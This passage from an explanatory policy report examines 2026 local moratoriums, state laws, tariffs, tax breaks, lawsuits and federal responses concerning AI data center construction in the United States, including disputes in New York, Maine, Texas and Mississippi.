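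Bommarito dated 130 moratoriums to the first four months of 2026, which also makes it more plausible that early restrictions contributed to the second-quarter fall in stalled projects. The dates in Data Center Watch's September newsletter had suggested that most came too late to contribute.

### Do developers go elsewhere?

Developers sometimes move after a dispute, as Tract did in Arizona. Louisville Public Media (2025) reported that in Oldham County, Kentucky, a company planning a $6 billion, 600 MW complex switched to another site and shrank the project after residents resisted. Both developers had already chosen a site before they moved. It's much harder to show that a moratorium diverted a developer who had never applied.

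Some apparent examples are weak. Three towns in northeast Wisconsin asked their county for a moratorium after Cloverleaf Infrastructure offered to buy land there, according to IB Madison's *Northeast Wisconsin towns approve resolutions calling for data center moratorium*. Cloverleaf had earlier helped start a project in Port Washington, where voters later restricted tax districts, but it may simply have been looking for its next site.

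A developer can sometimes avoid a county's moratorium by building within a city's limits. Mercer County, Kentucky, passed a one-year moratorium in August, but the small city of Burgin was considering annexing county land for a data center. The annexation would still allow the project, as Sonka (2026) explained in *A Kentucky county passes a data center moratorium*. Burgin postponed its vote after residents filled city hall.

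Many officials expect developers to move to places without restrictions. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns, although none had approached Harpersville. The mayor of Versailles, in Woodford County, gave a similar reason for that city's July moratorium. Restrictions can therefore spread even if few developers relocate, because each local government fears being the only one nearby without rules.

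A test of whether a new moratorium pushes developers into nearby counties would track land purchases and applications there and compare them with those in similar counties farther away. If developers move, they will probably favor places where local governments have little power to refuse them. Jim Holcomb, who voted for the moratorium in Hill County, Texas, thought this was already happening there. He said developers had found "a sweet spot in the state that has limited regulations" and were arriving too fast for the county to keep up.

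## What rules have states adopted or proposed?

Most of the new state rules make data centers pay more of their own costs. Only two states have paused projects statewide, both by order of the governor. New York paused state environmental permits for large data centers in July 2026, and Texas paused new grid connections in August. Both pauses came after the second quarter, so neither can account for any of the 45 projects in Data Center Watch's count.

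### How many bills became laws?

Data Center Watch's figure of about 30 statehouses combines bills and laws. ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026), which comes from a financial news service, counts them separately. By the time most legislatures were finishing their first session of the year, legislators in 46 states had filed around 200 bills. Sixteen of those states, about a third, had enacted a total of 30 laws. Data Center Watch's figure is lower than 46, presumably because it covers only April to June, when many legislatures had already adjourned.

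The number of bills found depends on the search. Data Center Watch's count of more than 300 in the first six weeks of 2026 matches one by MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation, and probably came from there. LexisNexis' *Data centers become public enemy No. 1 for some states* puts the number at only 170 in early February and nearly 300 by mid-May, counting only bills with "data center" in the title or summary. That search can miss bills that matter a lot to data centers, such as one that sets electricity rates for all very large customers.

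An analyst who tracks the bills for an environmental justice group found that only about 54 of 473 were meant to attract data centers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data center discontent drives state legislation surge* (2026).

Proposals for statewide moratoriums drew the most attention but produced the fewest laws. Data Center Watch counted them in 14 states in the first quarter, with sponsors from both parties. By July, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) had found them in 15, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). By then, proposals had failed in Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin.

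These bills also differed a lot in what they would have stopped. Their size thresholds included 1 MW in Virginia, 5 MW in South Carolina and 50 MW in South Dakota, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Most covered only new construction, but Wisconsin's would have prohibited existing data centers from operating.

### New York: a one-year pause on permits

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. It covers the construction or expansion of data centers that can draw at least 50 MW. According to a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside most permit applications that it had not judged complete by July 14.

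The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It doesn't affect local permits, so a town can still approve a large project during the pause, but the developer can't start until the state issues any environmental permits the project needs.

New York's Department of Public Service is preparing a general study of how data centers affect energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. The state normally studies such effects project by project. *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026) describes the year-long hold as time for the state to work out how to measure these effects. The study could eventually speed up approvals, because later reviews could rely on it instead of starting from nothing.

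The order also required the state's economic development agency to publish advice by mid-September on how communities can negotiate benefits from developers. The state had released new guidelines by September 24, when Data Center Watch's newsletter linked to a news report about them.

The legislature had passed a stricter moratorium on June 4, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The original version would have lasted three years.

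| | The legislature's bill | Hochul's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Peak demand above 20 MW | 50 MW or more |
| Pause | State permits, for one year | Incomplete applications for state environmental permits, for one year |
| Public involvement | A hearing in the host community, with 30 days' notice | Comments on the statewide study |
| Disclosure | Each project's energy use, water use, wastewater and financial benefits | The state will consider new water reporting rules |
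| Electricity costs | Utilities must create a separate class for large data centers | A working group will consider a grid fund that developers would pay into |
| Status | Passed June 4, 2026 | In force since July 14, 2026 |

Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work, while an order could take effect immediately, the Associated Press (2026) reported. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill, joined Hochul when the governor signed the order. Six weeks later, Gonzalez was still urging Hochul to sign the bill as well, according to *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026).

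*Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the bill was still awaiting a decision on September 2. Hochul finished acting on a batch of 61 bills on November 23, but *Full list* (Clark, 2026) highlights other measures. A statewide moratorium would presumably have led the list, so the bill was probably still undecided in early December. Whether it becomes law matters even with the order in force, because a governor can revoke an order alone, while only the legislature can repeal a law. The bill would also make hearings and disclosure lasting requirements.

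It's hard to say how much construction the order stopped. One estimate is the $10 billion in the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026) reports that by May, data centers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW to the state's grid. At the usual $10 million per megawatt, $10 billion would build only about 1 GW. The $10 billion therefore leaves out most of the 12 GW, possibly because those projects were too speculative to have announced values. The Associated Press noted that the largest data centers had not been going to New York anyway, which probably made a pause easier to adopt there than in Virginia.

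### Maine: a veto over one paper mill

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped data centers larger than 20 MW until November 2027 and created a council to plan for them. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24.

Mills supported a moratorium in principle. Her office's press release, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, quotes her as calling one "appropriate", given the effects of massive data centers in other states. But the bill would have stopped a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. According to the veto message by Mills (2026), the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had written to ask for an exemption, and she would have signed the bill if it had included one.

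Lawmakers had tried to add an exemption process for projects in Jay and Sanford, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, called the veto "simply wrong" and pointed out that the governor's own AI task force had recommended a plan for data centers. Both sides had a reasonable point, since a statewide moratorium would be weak if it exempted every town that wanted a data center, but would override local support if it allowed no exemptions.

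The House failed to override the veto on April 29. The vote was 72–65 in favor, 20 short of the required 92, two thirds of those voting. The Maine Wire (2026) reported that Democrats largely supported the override and Republicans largely opposed it.

Data Center Watch wrote on its first-quarter page that Maine came "within one House vote" of a statewide ban. If this refers to the vote margin, it is clearly wrong. It may mean that one more roll call in the House could have settled the matter, but overriding the governor's veto required both chambers, and Kail reports in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban* that the Senate voted 20–11 to sustain it.

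The 20 Senate votes may instead have been for the override. Democrats held 20 seats in the Senate and had supported the bill almost unanimously when it first passed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). An override would have needed 21 of 31 votes, so the Senate would have fallen one vote short, and Data Center Watch would have reported the correct margin but attributed it to the wrong chamber. The House vote would still have kept the veto in place.

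Maine still has no statewide moratorium, but data centers that open there on or after August 1, 2026, no longer qualify for certain tax incentives, including an exemption for business equipment, according to Thomson Reuters' *States diverge on data center tax incentives* (2026). Governor Janet Mills leaves office in January 2027, so supporters of a moratorium can try again under her successor.

### Texas: an audit that stopped the queue

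Texas acted because so many data centers were trying to connect to its grid. By August 2026, large users had asked for 474 GW of new power, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The data center share is about 427 GW, five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. The grid operator has to decide which of these requests to plan for.

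Texas already had Senate Bill 6, from June 2025, which requires users of 75 MW or more to disclose information about their plans and cut their electricity use when the grid is short of power, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). In June 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, also told state regulators to make data centers pay for the grid equipment they need, according to the Dallas Express' *Texas Gov. Abbott blocks data centers from raising residential electricity bills* (2026).

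On August 3 Abbott went further and directed the Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, to audit every data center waiting to connect. No more could move forward until the audit was finished. "Simply put, Texans must come first," he wrote, according to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*.

Developers in Texas have to report each project's owners, tax breaks, water source, cooling method and expected effect on the community, and how much of its power it will generate itself. Data centers already operating are exempt, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*.

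The order partly expanded existing plans. ERCOT had already intended to audit some projects, and Abbott changed the timetable and added questions (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). The pause was new. ERCOT had been about to start studying connection requests in groups instead of one at a time, and it postponed the first group, called Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

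The energy research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost their developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). If both figures cover the same projects, the cost would be up to about $300 million per gigawatt. That is about 3% of what it costs to build a gigawatt of data centers without the chips, so a developer who already planned to build would probably wait out the delay.

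Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that some companies, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, accepted Abbott's standards within a week. Well-funded developers may benefit, since every speculative request that the audit removes leaves more grid capacity for other projects.

In mid-August, ERCOT expected to examine up to 300 projects in its audit, but by mid-September it planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It aimed to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). There were no public reports in early December that ERCOT had finished or that Abbott had lifted the pause.

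Abbott has promised to work with the legislature in 2027 to make the new cost rules permanent and require annual reports on electricity and water use. His order gave residents a pause on data centers that didn't already have permission, which Texas counties probably lack the power to impose. But its purpose was to sort the queue, and a project with a complete application can pass the audit no matter how many neighbors object.

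### Who pays for the power lines?

The most common new rules are laws on electricity costs, which mainly rely on large-load tariffs. The following example uses invented but plausible numbers to show how the special rates and contract terms in one of these tariffs might work.

A developer orders 100 MW of power. The utility spends $120 million on lines and a substation and plans to recover the money over ten years, or $12 million a year before interest. It charges $10 a month for each kilowatt of demand, which comes to $12 million a year if the data center uses the full 100 MW.

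But if the data center never needs more than 40 MW, it pays only $4.8 million a year under an ordinary tariff, which charges for actual demand. The utility's other customers have to cover the remaining $7.2 million, which is $36 more a year for each household if there are 200,000 of them. A large-load tariff might require the data center to pay for at least 80% of the capacity it ordered. It would then pay $9.6 million a year, and each household would pay $12 more.

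If the data center closes after four years, the utility still has $72 million to recover. If the contract runs for ten years and includes an exit fee equal to the remaining minimum payments, the data center company owes $57.6 million. Without that fee, the households could owe the whole $72 million. The fee is only useful if the company can pay it, so a utility would also want a deposit or a guarantee from a richer parent company.

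State laws set different versions of these terms:

| Law | Applies from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota SB 135 (2026) | 10 MW | Data centers repay all the costs they cause, even if they leave or use less power |
| Oklahoma HB 2992 (2026) | 75 MW | Separate rates and contracts of at least ten years |
| Alabama SB 270 (2026) | 150 MW | Contracts cover the added costs and benefit other customers |

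South Dakota's law is the strictest of the three. Utilities there must set terms that recover the costs even if the developer halts the project, according to NCEL (2026), a network of environmentally minded state legislators. In the example above, the data center would have to cover all of the $12 million a year instead of 80%. Alabama's threshold is 15 times South Dakota's, so its law would not cover a 100 MW data center.

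Unusually, Tennessee's HB 1847 also requires a utility to publish a written finding, before it raises rates, that data centers did not cause the increase. That could be very hard to show where data centers have pushed up wholesale prices across a region. Large-load tariffs don't prevent such increases. According to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a campaign group's press release, New Jersey created a separate rate-setting process for data centers in July. Its residents will still pay PJM's auction prices because the state belongs to the PJM grid.

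States also regulate when data centers use power. If a data center can cut its demand for a few hours on the hottest days, the grid needs fewer power plants. According to NCSL's May 2026 overview, Texas requires large users to make these cuts, while Virginia's HB 284 only requires utilities to offer a voluntary program.

### Where may data centers go?

States have mostly let towns and counties decide where data centers can be built. The North Dakota Legislative Council found that most siting bills would preserve or expand local authority, and that states had generally avoided setting a uniform zoning category for data centers.

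Florida's SB 484, from 2026, is the most detailed example. It lets local governments refuse large data centers or set stricter standards for them than the state does. It also creates a dedicated permitting process for them and requires developers to reapply if they make a major change to a project, so a developer can't win approval for a modest building and then enlarge it without another review. South Dakota's SB 135 bars the state from overriding local limits or bans.

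Laws like these make a local refusal harder to overturn, though they don't stop any project by themselves. A developer challenging a refusal in Florida would have a harder time than Related Digital did in Michigan, where state law restricts a township's power to exclude a land use.

Some states want developers to sign a community benefit agreement, a binding contract that sets out what a data center will do for the people around it. Nebraska's LB 1010 requires one, and also makes data center owners pay to dismantle their facilities when they close. Two Michigan bills, HB 6137 and SB 1050, would go further by blocking local permits and the grid connection until the local government has signed. A township like Saline could then refuse a project by not signing, which it can't do today. However, a court might see such a refusal as another way to exclude data centers. The bills had not passed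 by July.

### Water

State water rules mostly require data centers to report their water use rather than reduce it. NCSL lists Nebraska's LB 1010 as an enacted reporting law, and similar bills in California, Oklahoma and Utah were still proposals in May. New Jersey's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

An annual report comes too late for residents deciding whether to oppose a project, because a data center has no water use to report until it opens. It's more useful to towns considering later projects, which can compare a developer's promises with how much water the company's other data centers used. New York's bill would require disclosure before the public hearing, when the information could still change the outcome. None of these measures caps how much water a data center can take, so a town that wants a limit still has to negotiate one itself.

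### Tax breaks

At least 38 states offer tax breaks specifically for data centers, according to NCSL. The most common is an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Texas and Virginia each lose more than $1 billion a year to these exemptions, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) from CBPP, a think tank that favors repealing them.

CBPP found that at least 25 states considered cutting data center tax breaks in 2026 and eight did. Only Maine repealed all of its tax breaks. Governors also acted on their own. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' programs, and Nebraska's governor barred data centers from the state's main business incentive program.

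Washington State made a narrower cut to its tax break. From July 2026, existing data centers have to pay sales tax when they replace their servers, according to Uptime Institute's *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026). New investment can still qualify for an exemption. Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) explains that lawmakers see replacement equipment as less likely to bring new economic development. At the state's 6.5% rate, a company that replaces $500 million of servers would owe $32.5 million, plus any local tax.

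Washington's law therefore collects more from data centers that can't easily leave, while the state still tries to attract new ones. Maine's law makes the state less attractive to new data centers. Maine's approach would help opponents of a proposed data center more, but Washington's probably raises more money because Maine has few data centers to tax.

Virginia's legislature ended its regular session without a budget because it couldn't agree on a tax exemption for data centers, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (2026). The group, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that exempting business equipment is ordinary good tax policy, not a subsidy. Economists generally prefer to tax what consumers buy rather than what businesses use to produce it. But a state that exempts data centers while taxing other businesses' equipment applies that principle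 unevenly.

The industry's main warning is that changing the exemptions "creates significant uncertainty" for investors, as Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told E&E News in *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts*. This argument is stronger against Washington's law, which affects companies that have already built data centers, than against Maine's, which gives new developers notice.

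### Secret agreements

Several states have tried to stop officials from signing nondisclosure agreements with data center developers. Delaware's legislature passed SB 312 on June 24, 2026, and in July the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. It would ban state agencies, counties and cities from signing any agreement that keeps the public from learning about a possible or actual large data center.

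Bills in Michigan and Ohio would fine violators up to $1,000. The fine is small relative to the value of these projects, but Ohio's bill would also void the agreement, which matters more because the developer could no longer enforce it. A Pennsylvania bill would instead tie the sales tax exemption to disclosure, giving developers a financial reason to avoid secrecy. Similar bills stalled or failed in nine other states.

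Two disclosure laws may not inform residents until after a project is approved. Florida's SB 484 requires officials to publish development agreements, but only after a 12-month exemption, and by then a project may have all its approvals. Oklahoma's HB 2992 requires large power users to notify the county and adjacent landowners within 60 days of buying land. Developers often complete the purchase only after winning approval, so neighbors could get the notice after the vote.

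### Do Republican and Democratic states act differently?

Republican-led and Democratic-led states differ much less on costs than on pauses. Republican-led Alabama, Florida, South Dakota, Tennessee and Utah have passed laws to protect other customers from data centers' electricity costs, as have Democratic-led Maryland, New Jersey and Oregon. MultiState found that 27 states were considering bills on large power users, and that federal pressure had done little to discourage even the president's allies. Voters in both parties worry about their electricity bills, and a legislator can support these laws without opposing data centers.

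Governors of both parties have also restricted tax breaks, with Democrats doing so in Illinois and Massachusetts and Republicans in Ohio and Nebraska. But the parties attach different conditions to the tax breaks that remain. West Virginia's lawmakers see data centers as customers for coal power, E&E News reported, while Michigan and Washington use incentives to promote clean energy.

Moratoriums are more partisan. Both Republicans and Democrats introduced them, but a single legislator can introduce a bill. Only two legislatures, Maine's and New York's, passed one, and Democrats controlled both. Texas is the main exception, though Abbott presented his pause as an audit to protect the grid rather than a judgment on whether the state should have more data centers.

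### Which rules actually stop projects?

Only the pauses in New York and Texas directly stop projects, and both are temporary. Laws that protect local authority can help a town block a project. Disclosure rules help opponents indirectly by giving residents more time to organize.

Cost rules rarely stop a serious project. In the tariff example, the data center pays $120 million over ten years for its grid equipment, while a 100 MW building costs about $1 billion excluding chips, so a company that can afford the building can probably afford the grid equipment too. A large deposit might deter a speculative developer with no tenant, but that project may never have gone ahead anyway. Losing a tax break is more likely to move a data center to another state than to stop it, at least while most states still offer one.

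State pauses could also distort Data Center Watch's next figures. Under its 2025 definitions, a project counts as "delayed" if it undergoes an extended regulatory review. If the analysts applied that literally to the Texas audit, they could add hundreds of projects to the third-quarter count, compared with 45 nationwide in the second quarter. Many of those projects may have faced no local opposition.

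## How have developers and the federal government responded?

Developers have offered concessions, spent money on politics and begun suing local governments. President Donald Trump has defended data centers and mocked the communities that oppose them. But his executive orders on AI and data centers do not change local zoning, and no court has decided how far Congress could go in overriding it.

### What developers offer

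| Response | Example from 2026 | Result or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for electricity and grid upgrades | Google, Meta, Microsoft and others made a pledge at the White House in March | Voluntary, and can't control prices in PJM's shared auctions |
| Generating power on site | xAI runs gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi | The NAACP sued in April |
| Cooling with little or no water | Related Digital's project in Saline Township, Michigan, broke ground in June under a ban on using water for cooling | The ban is part of a legal settlement, so the township can enforce it |
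| Paying for local improvements | Tract offered to fund water upgrades in Hanover County, Virginia | Supervisors refused the project in May |
| Shrinking the project | DC BLOX offered in July to drop its expansion beside the Nashville Zoo | The zoo turned the offer down |
| Building elsewhere | Tract still has approval for a larger site in Hanover County | The refusal blocked only one site |

These cases are little evidence that concessions win over committed opponents. Tract's and DC BLOX's offers failed, and Related Digital agreed to its terms in Saline Township only after suing. But the sample is biased because it leaves out most successes. If a developer satisfies the neighbors early, nobody organizes against the project and no tracker lists it.

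Larger payments might work better. The $14 million in the Saline settlement comes to about $6,100 per resident, though it went to services and farmland, not directly to residents. That isn't very far below the median rebate that would win over non-supporters in the University of Virginia survey, which was $10,000. A developer could rarely afford as much per person in a populous county.

Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, tried shrinking a much larger project. In May, commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance his plan for a 9 GW data center on 40,000 acres. After crowds protested, he promised in early June to halve the footprint, citing "alarm surrounding this project" (Fortune, 2026). The smaller site would still cover about 31 square miles, more than Manhattan. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that a local group, Alliance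 for a Better Utah, has also sued on behalf of five residents who claim that officials didn't consult them adequately.

The White House pledge has gained political support since March. Rowe (2026) reported in *WATCH LIVE* that Trump planned to announce on July 23 that 23 governors had signed it. Governors may matter more to the pledge than the companies do, because in many states they appoint the regulators who decide which customers pay for new power lines.

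Technology companies have also spent heavily on politics. Meta set up a super PAC operation to support AI, with expected midterm spending of about $65 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.) Google and Meta also lobbied against moratoriums and proposals to make data centers get their power from sources outside the grid. The companies are willing to promise to pay for their power, but they want to keep access to the grid, which also provides backup when a private plant fails.

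Eric Eve, a public affairs consultant, told the Daily Herald that the technology industry and utilities "have done a poor job proactively engaging with these communities". Consultants like Eve sell that kind of engagement. Information alone seems unlikely to win people over, but talking to residents early may help if the developer is willing to change the plan.

### Gas plants that create new opposition

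Generating power on site can shorten a data center's wait for electricity and keep some costs off other customers' bills, but a gas plant gives neighbors a new reason to object. People living near a data center in Virginia complained of noise, fumes and gas turbines, according to The Star's *Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres* (2026).

A data center planned in Homer City, Pennsylvania, will have seven gas-powered generating stations, which together will produce more power than all the residents of the Philadelphia area use, the Daily Herald reported. Chevron has agreed to supply a large Microsoft data center in West Texas with gas power for 20 years, according to *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* (Hallas, 2026).

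The best-documented dispute is over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary over the plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers the Colossus 2 data center across the state line in Memphis. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) reports that the plant is near homes, schools and churches and that the NAACP accuses xAI of running dozens of turbines without a permit. Mississippi's environmental agency had decided that temporary turbines didn't need one.

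The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls. It also seeks penalties of up to $124,426 per day for each violation, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). One violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million. Even with a separate violation for each of 24 turbines, the total would be about $1.1 billion, compared with $20 billion for the data center. An order to shut down the turbines is therefore probably the bigger threat to xAI.

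On June 15, the Justice Department sided with xAI in a lawsuit over data center gas turbines, asking to join the case and have it dismissed. The Defense Department argued that the data center was critical to national security because the military had used xAI's Grok system in the Iran war (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*).

Judge Debra Brown rejected the request on October 19, ruling that the Clean Air Act lets the government join a citizen's lawsuit but not end it. Regulators can block such a suit only by bringing their own case and pursuing it diligently, which the Environmental Protection Agency hadn't done. Four days later the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the case can't proceed over the government's objection.

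By late October, Brown hadn't decided whether the turbines needed permits. If the government wins its argument, residents will lose one of their few ways to enforce federal air pollution rules when regulators choose not to.

### Lawsuits against local governments

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* described a new group of lawsuits. Developers made three main kinds of claim:

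- Officials exceeded their authority. This claim is most promising where local governments have little power, as in Texas counties.
- Officials violated due process, for instance by changing the rules without a fair procedure.
- Officials violated equal protection by treating data centers worse than similar buildings. This is usually hard to prove in a zoning case, because a court will generally accept any rational reason for the difference.

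Developers were "already finding victory", according to the headline of TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. A developer's lawsuit can also succeed without a ruling if a small town can't afford to defend itself, as in Saline Township.

Developers sometimes have allies in state government. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers, and State Senator Paul Bettencourt promised a challenge, Hallas reported. San Marcos has a stronger position than a county would, because Texas cities have zoning powers that counties lack.

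State legislatures could also override local bans. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that this approach worked for housing but is unlikely to work for anything as unpopular as data centers.

### How Trump defended data centers

Trump defended data centers more aggressively as the summer of 2026 went on. In an interview published on August 7, he called Texas's pause on grid connections "a mistake" but added, "I'm not taking positions" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). By August 31, he had written on Truth Social that communities would turn data centers away only if they wished to be "backwards and poor" (*Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay 'backwards and poor'*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

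The same post promised "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place" to communities that accept data centers. Data centers can generate substantial tax revenue, but they create few permanent jobs.

Trump also claimed that data centers weren't taking power from the grid. "They're making their own power plants," he said in an interview reported in Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). Some are building their own plants, but data centers as a whole still draw heavily on utilities.

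Many Republicans kept their distance from Trump on data centers. Gioino (2026) wrote in the headline of *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’* that Trump's "own party wants nothing to do with it". In a memo, the Republican Senate campaign committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, ran an advertisement calling his opponent "Data Center David Crowley".

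### Did China cause the opposition?

There is little evidence that China caused the opposition, though China may well benefit if the United States builds fewer data centers, since the two countries compete in AI.

Trump has been inconsistent about whether China is behind the opposition to data centers. On June 4 he rejected the idea, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). On August 31 he wrote that China "could not be happier" with the movement. On September 10, when Fox News asked him why people didn't want data centers nearby, he replied, "a lot of people say that it's a China PR thing". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum went further in May, claiming that foreign propaganda was bombarding "any place that's trying to build data centers".

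The fact-checking site PolitiFact examined these claims on September 23. Tuquero (2026), in *Did Chinese influence shape US opposition to data centers?*, concluded that influence campaigns exist but that politicians exaggerate their effect. The main evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest:

- **Fake accounts.** In June, OpenAI reported that China-linked accounts had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. In August the social network X disclosed 200 suspected Chinese accounts doing something similar, out of a network of 200,000. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* points out that X didn't reveal how many people the accounts had reached. Darren Linvill, a media researcher at Clemson University, found that some of the posts had already appeared in OpenAI's report, so the two disclosures aren't independent. X also belongs to Musk,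 whose AI business needs data centers.
- **Reports by interest groups.** The Bitcoin Policy Institute described Chinese propaganda outlets and foreign billionaires trying to influence American opinion on AI, but its author acknowledged that "there is an organic opposition to data centers". Another group, Power the Future, claimed that the Sierra Club was under investigation for secretly taking Chinese and Russian money. PolitiFact found no evidence of a formal investigation or charge, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of its findings.
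- **The Utah dispute.** O'Leary claimed that China funded opponents of his project. Fox Business later broadcast a correction stating that O'Leary had no evidence for this, Media Matters (2026) reported. NPR checked the tax documents of Alliance for a Better Utah and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade.

The claim of foreign influence has some support. In *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Owen (2026) argues that actors linked to China's Communist Party have aggressively amplified American critics. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) dismisses most of the evidence but accepts that fringe groups funded by a billionaire aligned with the party may have helped block data centers in one or two places. For comparison, Data Center Watch counted 843 opposition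 groups.

Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact that "evidence of an attempt is not evidence of success". Showing success would require evidence that residents saw the propaganda and changed their minds because of it. Residents also had their own reasons to oppose data centers long before these disclosures. Those in Warrenton, Virginia, were fighting Amazon's data center in 2023, three years before OpenAI's report.

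Congressional Republicans are still looking into possible foreign involvement. In June they asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns, and in September two House Republicans asked environmental groups for information on foreign funding.

### Why can't Washington overrule a county?

The Constitution gives the federal government no general power over land use. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* explains that state and local governments typically have authority over where individual data centers are built, though some data centers may also need federal approvals.

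Trump's main order on data centers, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (July 23, 2025), is meant to speed up federal environmental reviews and directs the Commerce Department to support qualifying projects financially. It also lets four cabinet secretaries add other projects but sets no criteria for choosing them. The order doesn't override state permits, zoning or energy rules, as MultiState notes, so a faster federal permit doesn't help a developer who has lost a rezoning vote.

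A later order targeted state AI laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. It made an exception for data center infrastructure and permitting, according to 930 AM The Answer's *Texas Republicans at odds with Trump AI expansion goals into rural areas*.

Congress could do more by overriding local limits on data centers. A moratorium on state and local AI regulation that the House passed in May 2025 would have done so, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, but it never became law. The advocacy group opposes such limits on local power, but Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, read one version of the bill the same way. He told E&E News in *Data center boom creates political conundrum for the GOP* that it would have overridden "even local zoning decisions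 for data centers".

According to Legis1's summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report, Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to regulate where companies build data centers, because lower courts treat the internet as part of that commerce. Federal law could then displace, or preempt, local rules. But no court has ruled on whether the commerce power covers data centers, and Davidson (2026) reports that analysts see a "legal minefield".

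Even if the courts agreed, Congress couldn't order a county board to approve a data center, because the anti-commandeering doctrine bars it from directing state officials or lawmakers to act. It could instead give developers a federal right to build despite a local ban, and put a federal agency in charge of approvals. The law firm Bracewell (2026) says gas pipelines offer a precedent for federal intervention. But a pipeline that crosses several states can fail if one county refuses it, whereas a data center can usually be built elsewhere, so the argument for overriding a county is weaker for data centers.

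For now, Washington has more practical ways to help developers:

- **Federal land.** Congress has full authority over it. In the summer of 2026 the administration approved a data center on public land in Boulder City, Nevada, without giving residents a say, according to Hoplamazian (2026), in *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers*. Boulder City's voters defeated a measure in November to allow data centers in one area, but a city vote can't overturn a federal decision about federal land. Public land is also exempt from state and local taxes, as the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* points out, so a town could get the data center without much of the revenue.
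- **Money.** Congress can offer tax credits or attach conditions to grants. The conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and states must have a real choice to refuse.
- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department can support a developer in court, as it did for xAI.

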